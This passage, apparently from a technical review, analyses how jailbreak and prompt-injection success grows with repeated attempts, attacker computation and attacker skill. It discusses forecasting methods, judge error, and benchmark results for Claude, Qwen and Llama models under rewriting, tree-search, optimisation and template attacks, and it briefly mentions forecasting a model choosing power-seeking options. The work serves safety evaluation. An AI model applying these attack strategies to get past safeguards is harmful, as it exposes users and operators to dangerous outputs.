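As N grows, the second bracket approaches N^(−α) while the first does not change, so the attack failure rate falls in proportion to N^(−α). Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive this result in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* and find that common attacks typically have α below 1 and β below 2. In that range, the simple form is accurate to within about one percentage point for 20 or more attempts. Their α corresponds to the exponent b that Hughes and colleagues fitted.

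Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. These values give an average chance of 9.1% per attempt. The table compares the resulting failure rate with the rate for a test set in which every request has exactly that chance.

| Attempts per request | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack failure rate, Beta-distributed p | 91% | 59% | 26% | 11% | 4% |
| Attack failure rate, equal p | 91% | 39% | 0.007% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

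A test with one attempt per request couldn't distinguish these two cases. In the first row, each further tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the failure rate by 10^(−0.4), or about 0.4.

Feng and colleagues stress that a fitted α is specific to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests. Adding a few dozen very resistant requests to a test would lower α without any change to the model. An exponent from one test set therefore isn't a general measure of how well a model resists repeated attempts.

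### Why there is no safe number of attempts

By definition, ASR@N can't fall as N grows, so a rise in it isn't evidence that repetition weakens a model. Each attempt in these tests starts a new conversation, so the model is in the same state at the thousandth attempt as at the first, and the attacker has just had more chances. To find out whether repetition weakens a model, a tester would have to check whether later attempts succeed more often than earlier ones.

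Measured values can still fall as N increases if the tester collects a new batch of responses for each N, because batches vary by chance. Hughes and colleagues avoided this by repeatedly sampling from a single set of recorded attempts.

When attempts are independent, there is also no threshold at which the risk suddenly jumps. The chance that the first success comes at attempt N is p(1 − p)^(N−1), which is highest at N = 1 and then falls. The cumulative risk curve for a single request is therefore steepest at the start, as is any average of such curves. With p = 0.001, the risk is 0.1% after one attempt, 1.0% after ten and 9.5% after a hundred.

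The risk has no sudden danger point, though a graph can make it look as if it does. On a logarithmic axis, the curve for this request looks flat for a long time and then climbs from 10% to 90% between about 105 and 2,300 attempts. The climb looks abrupt only because the axis compresses those 2,200 attempts into a little more than one tenfold step. A company that allows 100 attempts has accepted about a 10% risk on this request and a much higher one on easier requests.

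A real threshold would need something that connects the attempts, such as an attack that improves with each refusal. An operator can also create one by suspending an account after a set number of suspicious requests.

### When the better attack depends on the number of attempts

Rankings can reverse as attempts are added, just as they can when the change to an image grows. Suppose that attack A has a 50% chance of succeeding per attempt on half of the requests and no chance on the others, while attack B has a 10% chance on all of them. A leads by 25% to 10% after one attempt. B overtakes it on the seventh, with 52% to just under 50%, and A can never pass 50%.

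Feng and colleagues found a reversal of this kind on GPT-4.1-mini when they compared the random text changes used by Hughes and colleagues with ADV-LLM, an attack in which a specially trained language model writes the jailbreak prompts. ADV-LLM had the higher ASR on HarmBench with one attempt per request, but by 15 attempts the random changes had overtaken it. ADV-LLM would therefore have looked more dangerous in a single-attempt evaluation, even though almost anyone could make 15 attempts with random changes.

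The number of attempts can change the ranking of models as well as attacks. A model that fails often on only a few requests can look worse than one with a small chance of failing on every request when testers make one attempt per request, but better when they make a hundred.

### Current figures for prompt injection

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports attack success at several numbers of attempts on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark has 37 scenarios in which an AI agent writes code, uses software tools or operates a computer's graphical interface. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks from public competitions, favouring those that worked on many models. The Claude models ran without safeguards designed specifically against prompt injection.

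| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate at 15 attempts, 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Rates also differed widely between the settings included in the average. Fable 5.1's rate at 15 attempts was 4.1% in the graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and zero with software tools.

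Fable 5.1's rate rises almost in proportion to the number of attempts. The formula predicts this whenever p is very small, whether or not the scenarios differ, because 1 − (1 − p)^N is then close to Np. The curve up to 15 attempts is therefore of little use for predicting the rate at 1,000. It is also based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. Fable 5's curve already bends. After 15 attempts, Gray Swan measured a rate about two points below the 8.6% that a fixed 0.6% chance per attempt would give.

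The bend is much clearer in a longer test of an earlier model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that especially strong attacks in Gray Swan's test succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had a 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table because the attacks were different.

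Anthropic has since released newer models. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, Anthropic reports that the model was similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November.

### Two hundred attempts, with and without safeguards

The Fable 5.1 card also includes much harder tests, in which an automated attacker gets 200 attempts at each scenario. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios used in the test, an advantage that real attackers rarely have. For each model, Anthropic gives the share of all attempts that succeeded, which is roughly the average ASR@1, and the number of scenarios with at least one success, which corresponds to ASR@200.

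The table shows results for the stronger of two attackers on 40 coding scenarios. The probes are a safeguard that checks the material an agent fetches for signs of injected instructions. "Thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before it acts.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, thinking | 57% | 38 | 13% | 36 |
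| Fable 5, thinking | 87% | 40 | 34% | 39 |
| Opus 5, thinking | 91% | 40 | 18% | 40 |
| Sonnet 5, thinking | 19% | 36 | 16% | 35 |
| Sonnet 5, no thinking | 40% | 40 | 38% | 40 |

The two measures don't always rank the models in the same order. Without probes, Sonnet 5 with no thinking resisted more attempts than Fable 5.1, but the attacker eventually broke it in all 40 scenarios, compared with 38 for Fable 5.1. In a similar test with 14 graphical-interface scenarios, 3.6% of attempts against Opus 5 without thinking succeeded, breaking it in four scenarios, while 2.5% of attempts against Fable 5 succeeded, breaking it in six. Each reversal depends on a difference of only two scenarios, so these results are weak evidence about which model is safer.

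The figures for Fable 5.1 also describe more than one model. When a classifier flags a request as possibly dangerous, the system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64% of the requests in the coding test above. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, so every success came through Opus 4.8. The combined system's curve is the relevant one for risk because that system is what an attacker faces, but it is weak evidence of how Fable 5.1 would do alone.

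The probes reduced the success rate on Opus 5 from 91% of attempts to 18%, yet the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios. At 18%, an attacker needs five or six attempts on average instead of about one, which makes no difference to someone with 200. Against the weaker of the two attackers, the same probes reduced the rate on Opus 5 from 2.7% to 0.4% and the number of broken scenarios from 27 to 11. That number could fall further for the weaker attacker because its success over many attempts was not already close to certain. Safeguards had an intermediate effect on the earlier Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that they lowered its failure rate in a graphical interface after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

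Anthropic's strongest safeguards combine the probes with a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions. A separate test used 110 web-browsing scenarios with ten attempts at each. Attackers broke Fable 5.1 in ten scenarios without safeguards and in none with both layers active. The true share of scenarios that attackers can break with both layers active could still be as high as about 2.7%, at 95% confidence. This upper limit applies only to attackers who stop after ten attempts.

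## Forecasting failure beyond the tested number of attempts

A test of 400 requests with 10,000 attempts each produces four million responses, and a judge has to label every one. Making 100 attempts per request and extrapolating the curve requires only 40,000 responses. The forecast then depends mostly on the requests that rarely or never produced a failure during the test, and testers have the least information about those.

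### A power law anchored to the last measurement

Feng and colleagues turned their formula for Beta-distributed chances of success into a forecasting method called SABER. The tester makes n attempts on each request, counts the successes, and finds the Beta distribution that makes those counts most likely. Its α is the exponent with which the attack failure rate should fall, so the rate measured at n attempts gives a forecast for any larger number N:

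ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose ASR@100 is 60% and α is 0.3. After 100 attempts, the attack has failed on 40% of requests. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies that share by 10^(−0.3), or about 0.5, so the forecast ASR is about 80% at 1,000 attempts and 90% at 10,000.

The formula can also be solved for the number of attempts needed to reach a given ASR. To reach 95%, the attack's failure rate must fall from 40% to 5%, a factor of 8. That takes 8^(1/0.3), or 1,024, times as many attempts, about 102,000 per request. This estimate is very sensitive to α. It drops to about 18,000 if α is 0.4 and rises to 3.3 million if α is 0.2, although the forecast ASR at 10,000 attempts only ranges from 84% to 94% across the same values of α.

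To test SABER, Feng and colleagues combined three attacks, two target models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. For each of the twelve combinations, they made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests, then predicted ASR@1000 from a random sample of 100 attempts per request. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but its abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the twelve errors in its results table.) A simpler method was off by 12.04 points on average. It assumes that each request's success rate in the sampled attempts will stay the same, so it treats any request with no successes in the sample as permanently safe.

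SABER's largest miss was 6.05 points, when it forecast 82.5% for random text changes on GPT-4.1-mini and the actual figure was 88.6%. Its forecasts were too low in nine of the twelve cases and too high in two. An exponent that rises with the number of attempts would produce such underestimates.

Some testers skip the Beta distribution and fit a straight line to the measured curve on logarithmic axes. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why this works badly. The points on the curve all come from the same responses, so they are not independent, and some are more precise than others. The early part of the curve may also follow a different power law from the later part. For example, if the attack failure rate after N attempts is 0.95N^(−0.6) + 0.05N^(−0.1), it is 28% at 10 attempts and 9% at 100. A line through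 those two points predicts 1.0% at 10,000 attempts, but the true value is 2.4%, because the second term falls more slowly and makes up most of the total by then.

Kazdan and colleagues fit a Beta distribution to the success counts, much as in SABER, and use most of their test attempts on the requests that look hardest so far. Their formula for the best allocation gives the most attempts to requests whose chance of success per attempt is near 1/(2N), where N is the number of attempts in the forecast. For a forecast at 1,000 attempts, that chance is 0.05%. Testing more requests also helps. In a simulation with 10,000 total attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests.

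A Beta distribution implies that every request eventually succeeds if it is tried enough times. A filter might make some requests fail every time, and Feng and colleagues provide a version of their formula for this case, in which the ASR levels off below 100%. A short test can't show which version applies, because a request with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success per attempt will almost certainly fail 100 times in a row, just like one with no chance at all.

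### When even the safest request can fail

The failure rate can also fall faster than a power law. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, derive a form in which the attack failure rate after N attempts is proportional to

N^(−ν) × e^(−μN).

Here ν plays the same role as α in SABER, and μ sets the strength of an additional exponential factor. That factor appears when even the safest requests have some minimum chance of an unsafe answer on each attempt. The minimum is 1 − e^(−μ), or about 1% when μ is 0.01. If the chance is arbitrarily close to zero for some requests, μ is zero and only the power law remains.

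A strong attack can create this minimum by raising the chance of failure on every request. Halder and colleagues compared harmful requests with and without added text that an optimisation program had generated to break the model. (They call this prompt injection, but it is a jailbreak in the sense used here.) They tested Llama and OLMo models, with Mistral-7B as the judge. Without the added text, the failure rate followed a power law.

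Under attack, the curve for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct departed far from a power law, while that of a stronger model, labelled GPT-Turbo-4.5 in the paper, stayed close to one. The paper concludes that the form of the curve depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training. If so, an exponent measured with a weak attack could greatly underestimate how fast a strong attack succeeds.

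They also built a simplified theoretical model in which possible answers form clusters, some of them unsafe. A weak attack makes the unsafe clusters slightly more likely but leaves a few requests almost perfectly safe. A strong attack gives the unsafe clusters substantial probability for every request, which produces the exponential factor.

### An exponent that rises with the number of attempts

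Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the power law was never exact. The argument borrows from the physics of particles escaping over energy barriers. In simplified notation, the chance that one attempt succeeds is

p = e^(−(A + H/T)),

with a maximum of 1. A is a fixed barrier that depends on the request. H is a second barrier that changes with each random alteration of the request, and T is the temperature setting. A higher temperature makes the second barrier easier to cross but not the first. Five numbers describe a whole model under a given attack: the average and spread of the fixed barriers, the average and spread of a parameter that governs the changing ones, and the correlation between the two.

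If the attacker collects one response per alteration, the forecast depends only on the average chance of success on each request. This chance equals e^(−E), where E is the request's effective barrier. For Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the average E was 0.72 before post-training and 4.40 after it, which correspond to typical chances of about 49% and 1.2% per attempt.

Biroli finds that the barrier E roughly follows a bell curve across requests, which makes the exponent rise. A bell curve thins out faster further from its centre, so each tenfold drop in p leaves a smaller fraction of the remaining requests than the one before, whereas under a power law the fraction stays the same. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore reduces the failure rate by a larger factor than the last. For large N, the exponent grows roughly in proportion to log N, and more slowly when the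 barriers are widely spread.

The exponent rose in a run of 10,000 attempts per request on the post-trained Qwen2.5-7B. Two automated judges, Granite Guardian and the HarmBench classifier, labelled the same responses.

| Attempts per request | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent, Granite labels | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Exponent, HarmBench labels | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

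Biroli also looked for the changing barrier inside a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. A simple readout of the model's internal state before it answered predicted much of the variation in success between alterations of the same request. Shifting that state in the direction that should lower the barrier raised the jailbreak rate from 5.6% to 16.4%. The opposite shift reduced it to 2.2%, and equally large shifts in random directions had almost no effect. This supports the idea that alterations change the chance of success, but the evidence for the bell-curve shape comes from the measured success rates.

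### The same start, very different forecasts

The next table uses invented numbers to show how much the choice of formula matters. All four curves have an attack failure rate of 40% at 100 attempts and are equally steep there, with an exponent of 0.3.

| Attack failure rate after | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in five requests unbreakable | 40% | 25% | 21% |
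| Fixed power law | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Rising exponent | 40% | 17% | 4.5% |
| Power law with exponential factor | 40% | 10% | practically 0 |

A tester who knew only the height and steepness of the curve at 100 attempts couldn't choose between these forecasts. To compare real forecasts, Biroli used 400 requests from AdvBench, another public set of harmful requests. The attack added random noise to the numbers that represent the request inside the AI model, so it requires access to the model's internals. A smaller check with random text changes supported the same general model of how failure grows.

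Biroli fitted three models (the barrier model, a Beta distribution like SABER's, and a simple power law) to data from up to 100 alterations per request, then compared their forecasts with the failure rates measured at up to 10,000 alterations. In the table, a factor of 1.2 means a typical forecast was about 1.2 times too high or too low. The "both" rows count a response as a jailbreak only when the two judges agree.

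| Model and labels | Barrier model | Beta fit | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Granite | 1.2 | 1.6 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 1.04 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, both | 1.05 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Granite | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both | 1.05 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The barrier model was the most accurate in every row, but its fit used 30,000 responses per request, 300 to each of the 100 alterations, to forecast a run of 10,000. SABER's own tests used 100 responses per request. Biroli also doesn't mention tying the competing Beta forecast to the last measured ASR, which Feng and colleagues found usually improved accuracy.

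The barrier model's advantage partly carried over to new requests. After fitting it to a random half of the AdvBench requests, Biroli forecast results for the other half to within a factor of 1.2 under the two stricter sets of labels, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 for the Beta fit. But on 200 requests from HarmBench, every method did about equally well under the stricter labels. All five models in the study were open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and only the two Qwen models were tested in the long runs, so the results may not apply to the leading models.

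### When the hardest request takes over

In a finite test set, an exponential tail will eventually appear even if nothing in the model's behaviour would otherwise cause one. The failure rate over 400 requests is the average of 400 exponentials, one per request. Once the number of attempts, N, is well above 1/p for the hardest request, that request accounts for nearly all of the remaining failure rate, which then falls exponentially as (1 − p)^N / 400.

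Biroli saw this happen on Qwen2.5-3B under Granite's labels. The hardest request had a measured chance of failure of nearly 1% per attempt, so it began to dominate after about 110 attempts, and the exponent later rose from about 2 to about 100. Random subsets of the 400 requests showed the same break, which came later in larger subsets. If all requests instead shared a minimum chance of failure, the break would come at roughly the same point regardless of the number of requests.

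This weakens the case that an exponential tail is a property of the model, but it doesn't refute Halder and colleagues' result. They used optimised strings, and the barrier model excludes attacks that refine a prompt step by step. Both accounts predict that a strong attack will make the exponential tail start at a smaller N, because it raises the chance of success on the hardest request. The accounts differ on whether the tail would keep moving to larger N as the test set grew. Repeating the attack on Llama-3.2-3B with several times as many requests would help settle this.

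### How judge errors change the tail

Both SABER and the barrier model forecast a judge's labels, so a forecast can be accurate about the labels and wrong about actual harm. With a judge that has a true-positive rate TPR and a false-alarm rate FPR, a request with a true chance p per attempt appears to have a chance of

FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p.

If a judge misses some successes but raises no false alarms, p looks smaller by a constant factor. When the judge catches half of the successes, 2,000 attempts look roughly like 1,000, and a power law keeps its exponent. False alarms change the curve's form, because the measured p for any request can't fall below the false-alarm rate. The judge's labels therefore meet the condition for an exponential tail, even if the model would never answer some of the requests. With a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, the exponential fall begins to dominate after about 330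 attempts.

Biroli checked the judges by hand-labelling 500 responses from the long Qwen2.5-3B run without seeing the judges' verdicts, and set aside 37 unclear cases. After adjustment for how often each combination of verdicts occurred, only 14% of the responses Granite flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those the HarmBench classifier flagged and 88% of those both flagged.

Granite's errors were worst on the hardest requests, which affect the tail most. People reviewed 97 responses to the 20 hardest requests that only Granite had flagged, and found just 2 harmful. Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of responses to those requests, which accounts for almost all of the apparent jailbreaks. The exponential tail in this run is therefore largely a result of Granite's errors. By Granite's labels, the attack succeeded at least 90 times in 10,000 attempts on each of the 400 requests. When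 the same responses counted as harmful only if both judges flagged them, the attack never succeeded on 39 requests.

A stricter judge, by contrast, misses more harmful responses. Of the harmful responses that at least one judge caught, the HarmBench classifier found only 30% and Granite 85%. People also found 3 harmful responses among 96 that neither judge had flagged. If that share held for all 3.8 million such responses, the judges missed about 120,000 harmful ones, roughly four times as many as they caught. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range of 1 to 9% for the share, but it suggests that agreement between two judges doesn't give the true curve either.

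Other evidence suggests that Granite's low precision is not unusual. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports an audit in which people judged only 1,437 of 6,642 flagged responses (22%) to be harmful. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a more reassuring conclusion, based on 400 flagged responses graded by two people. False alarms often distorted the results of repeated sampling less than those of a single response, because most successful runs contained several harmful answers. If half of all flags are correct and the errors are independent, a request with one flag has a 50% chance of having produced a harmful answer, but a request with five flags has a 97% chance. Even if false alarms matter little for most requests, they can still distort results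 for the hardest ones, where flags are rare and nearly all of them may be false.

### Failures at deployment scale

The methods above forecast the share of requests that an attack will break. A company with millions of users may care more about whether any request leads to a serious failure. The two risks can grow at very different rates. In Feng and colleagues' simulation settings (α = 0.4 and β = 4), an attacker who makes 50 attempts on one randomly chosen request succeeds about 66% of the time, while an attacker who tries 50 different requests once each has a 99% chance of at least one success.

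This second kind of risk depends most on the queries that most easily elicit the behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it will show a given behaviour. They then use the ten highest probabilities in a small test to forecast how the highest probability grows as the number of queries increases, assuming that its negative logarithm follows a power law in the number of queries.

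For example, suppose that the most dangerous 1 in 100 queries each have at least a one-in-a-million probability of causing a failure, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 have at least a one-in-ten-thousand probability. The negative natural logarithm of the probability falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or two thirds of its earlier value. If it falls to two thirds again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the most dangerous query in 10,000 will have a failure probability of about 0.2%, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 1.7%. A test with 1,000 queries and one response to each would probably have found no failures.

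Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most tests, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the target model's word probabilities, so they didn't need a judge. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

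Over a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Some of the others missed by much more, since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, forecasting too low is more dangerous than forecasting too high. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test queries.

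They also forecast aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once. This risk can be high even if each query is unlikely to cause a failure. With 100,000 queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the aggregate risk is about 10%.

One specific answer is only a stand-in for harmful help in general, so Jones and colleagues ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku that counted any response containing a key term. In three quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. The method also worked on behaviour that no attacker had tried to produce. With 100,000 sets of developer instructions, it predicted the highest chance that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a misaligned option, such as seeking power, with an average error of 5 percentage points.

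These tests covered deployments up to a thousand times larger than the evaluation, with queries for both always drawn from the same source. SABER and the barrier model similarly assume that later attempts are no better than earlier ones. An attacker who learns from each refusal breaks that assumption, so none of these forecasts would apply.

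## Computing effort and skill of the attacker

An attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed much sooner than one who makes independent attempts. In a rewriting attack, a second AI model reads the target's refusal and rewrites the request. In a tree search, the second model writes several versions of the request, a scorer rates the target's responses, and the attack continues from the versions that scored best. An optimisation attack calculates which small changes to the text would make a harmful answer more likely. It needs access to the target's internals, so attackers can run it directly only on models with public weights.

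When an attacker uses feedback from earlier attempts, the success rate can rise sharply past some threshold, which can't happen with independent attempts. Suppose the chance of success is 1% at the first step and doubles at each step after that. The attack will have succeeded 7% of the time after three steps, 28% after five and 82% after seven. If the chance stayed at 1% per step, the figure after seven steps would be 7%.

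### Measuring effort in computing operations

The number of steps is a poor measure of an attacker's effort, because a step of one attack can take far more computation than a step of another. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts arithmetic operations instead. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens (pieces of words) takes about 2 × N × L operations, or about 4 trillion for a 7-billion-parameter model and a 300-token response. One step of the paper's optimisation attack takes about 180 trillion operations on the same model, because it tests more than a hundred candidate changes on the target.

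This scale has gaps. An attacker who copies a ready-made jailbreak from the internet does no computing, as *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) notes. For closed models, outsiders usually don't know how many operations a response takes. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, therefore count calls to the target model, which the company running it can also see and limit.

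In a comparison of eleven attacks, the ranking depended on the number of calls. On Llama 3.1 8B, a tree search beat random text changes by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but after 100 calls the random changes led by 96.0% to 91.5%. After 100 calls, the random changes averaged 81.3% across five target models and the tree search averaged 70.3%, so using feedback doesn't guarantee a better attack.

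One rewriting attack succeeded on 98.7% of requests with an average of about four calls to the target model. It kept calls low by having its own model rewrite and check prompts before sending them, work that a company can't detect by counting calls. Another adaptive attack succeeded about 90% of the time on two Llama models but only 38.5% and 16% of the time on two gpt-oss models. The researchers suspect that the gpt-oss refusals were so uniform that the attack had little to learn from. If so, uninformative refusals could make an adaptive attack behave more like independent attempts.

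### How success grows with computation

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, fitted a saturating exponential to success against computing operations. Such a curve has the general form

success = M × (1 − e^(−kC)),

where C is the computation spent, M is the ceiling and k sets how fast the curve approaches it. With a ceiling of 80%, the curve reaches 51% when kC is 1, 69% when it is 2 and 76% when it is 3. Each further unit closes the same fraction of the remaining gap.

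They applied this form to four kinds of attack: optimisation, rewriting, repeated sampling with selection, and a genetic method that varies and combines prompts. Prompt-based attacks tended to gain more success per operation than optimisation. To find out why, Wang and colleagues started both kinds from the same state and found that the prompt-based updates made better progress. Misinformation was typically easier to elicit than other kinds of harm.

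The fitted ceiling describes a method only within the range of computation tested. It doesn't prove that the remaining requests are safe, because an average over easy and hard requests can flatten for a while and then rise again.

Ehghaghi and colleagues also found that prompting took less computation than optimisation. They gave each attack up to ten steps on 200 HarmBench requests. The table shows the average computation, in trillions of operations, that each attack needed to succeed on half the requests against three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. The template attack inserts the request into a randomly chosen, pre-written prompt that disguises it.

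| Model size (parameters) | Optimisation | Rewriting | Templates | ASR, optimisation | ASR, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20 | 16 | 8 | 99% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 174 | 34 | 13 | 81% | 98% |
| 7 billion | 400 | 39 | 23 | 73% | 94% |

Optimisation takes twenty times as much computation against the largest model as against the smallest. Most of this increase comes from model size, because the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters and so needs about 15 times as much computation for each operation on the text. The drop in the ASR from 99% to 73% is better evidence of greater resistance. However, the larger models were hardly more resistant to templates.

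The totals in the table are rough. By the paper's formula and stated input lengths, a single verdict from its 8-billion-parameter judge would take about 30 trillion operations, more than several of the totals listed.

An attacker can also save computation by optimising against a small open model and sending the resulting text to a larger one. In one such test, the ASR on the larger model rose quickly and then levelled off at about 15%, probably because further optimisation improved the text only for the small model.

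Extra safety training didn't always make attacks harder. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an open model whose developers published it at each stage of training. The template attack succeeded on every request before post-training and on 50% after the model had learned from example answers. The ASR then rose to 67% and 90% after the next two stages. In a separate test, safety training of a small Qwen3 model lowered the ASR of rewriting from 98% to 75% but raised that of optimisation from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the safety training using attacks in natural language, whereas optimisation finds strings of text unlike anything in that training. The computing effort needed to break the safety-trained model also differed about fivefold between types of harm, and was highest for harassment and lowest for cybercrime.

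### How a fixed budget makes hard requests look safe

An attack can need far more computing for a few requests than it does on average. Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, tested an optimisation attack on 40 open models, with 100 harmful requests for each. The attack works in rounds of up to ten optimisation steps and increases its effort when progress stalls. With no limit on the number of rounds, it succeeded on every request for every model.

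| Model | Median rounds | Mean rounds | Maximum rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 1.6 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 4.5 | 316 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 2 | 16.9 | 926 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 31 | 65.0 | 402 |

On MiMo-7B-RL, half the requests took two rounds or fewer, but one took 926, more than the other 99 combined. On Mistral 7B, a single request accounted for about 70% of all rounds. Requests differ even more in compute than in rounds, because the attack samples more responses per round when it is making little progress.

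A test with a fixed limit on effort counts these hard requests as failed attacks. Xiu and colleagues used a limit of 30 rounds when they compared their attack with others. With that limit, the ASR on GPT-OSS-20B would have been 50% at most, since the median request took 31 rounds. Without it, the same attack reached 100% on the same model and requests. A developer who saw only the first figure might conclude that safety training had made half the requests safe, when it had only increased the number of rounds the attack needed.

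The 100% figure also needs some caution, because an automated scorer decided when each attack had succeeded, using the same five qualities that guided the attack, such as harmfulness and relevance. False positives accumulate over many rounds as they do over many attempts, so some of the longest searches may have ended in a scoring error instead of a real jailbreak.

Larger models usually took more rounds to break. The mean rose from 2 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 56 for the 32-billion-parameter version. But another 32-billion-parameter model, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's outputs, took only 6, so size only weakly predicts how many rounds a particular model will take.

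### When the target is more capable than the attacker

Rewriting and tree search depend on the skill of the model that writes the prompts. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* tested this with more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models. The attackers imitated human red-teamers, who try to break a model to find its weaknesses. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Attackers with higher scores on the social-science parts of a general knowledge test also tended to succeed more often, which suggests that skill at persuasion matters.

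The study uses these trends to derive a formula for predicting attack success. If the trends continue, human attackers, whose skill stays roughly fixed, will succeed less and less often as models improve. That prediction applies to people who work alone. An attacker who uses a newer AI model to write the prompts benefits from the same progress as the target's developer. A model already in use stays the same while new attackers become more capable, so its failure rate can rise, and a test result from its release date may soon understate that rate.

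An attacker less capable than its target can still do considerable damage. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) attacked three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests, using open models of about 30 billion parameters that were almost certainly much less capable than their targets. A response counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of five AI judges from different companies found it harmful. The table shows the ASR for each kind of attack.

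| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as codes and role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | – |
| One persuasive rewording, no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Repeated rewriting | 7.7% | 4.7% | – |
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

(The rewriting tests covered only some types of harm, and fewer for Fable 5 than for Opus 4.8.)

Fixed disguises almost never worked here, although they needed the least computation to break the small open models that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested. An attack's efficiency on one model is therefore a poor predictor of its efficiency on another.

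Feedback helped a lot against Fable 5, where tree search succeeded about twelve times as often as a single persuasive rewording. Against Fable 5.1, it raised the success rate by only about one percentage point. Just over half of the successful tree searches against each model succeeded at the first step, and Franco concludes that deeper searches bring diminishing returns. But a mix of easy and hard requests would produce this pattern anyway. The searches also went only three steps deep, and the long searches on MiMo-7B-RL show how much a three-step test can miss.

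Fable 5.1 was less robust than the older Fable 5. When Franco combined the persuasion and tree-search results, the attack success rate was 5.8% for Opus 4.8, 2.7% for Fable 5 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1. Part of Fable 5's advantage came from returning empty responses, which it did for 44% of these attacks, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8 and 24% for Fable 5.1. Among the attacks that got an answer, tree search succeeded at similar rates on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 (10.1%, 9.7% and 12.1%), but persuasion's success rate varied widely (3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%).

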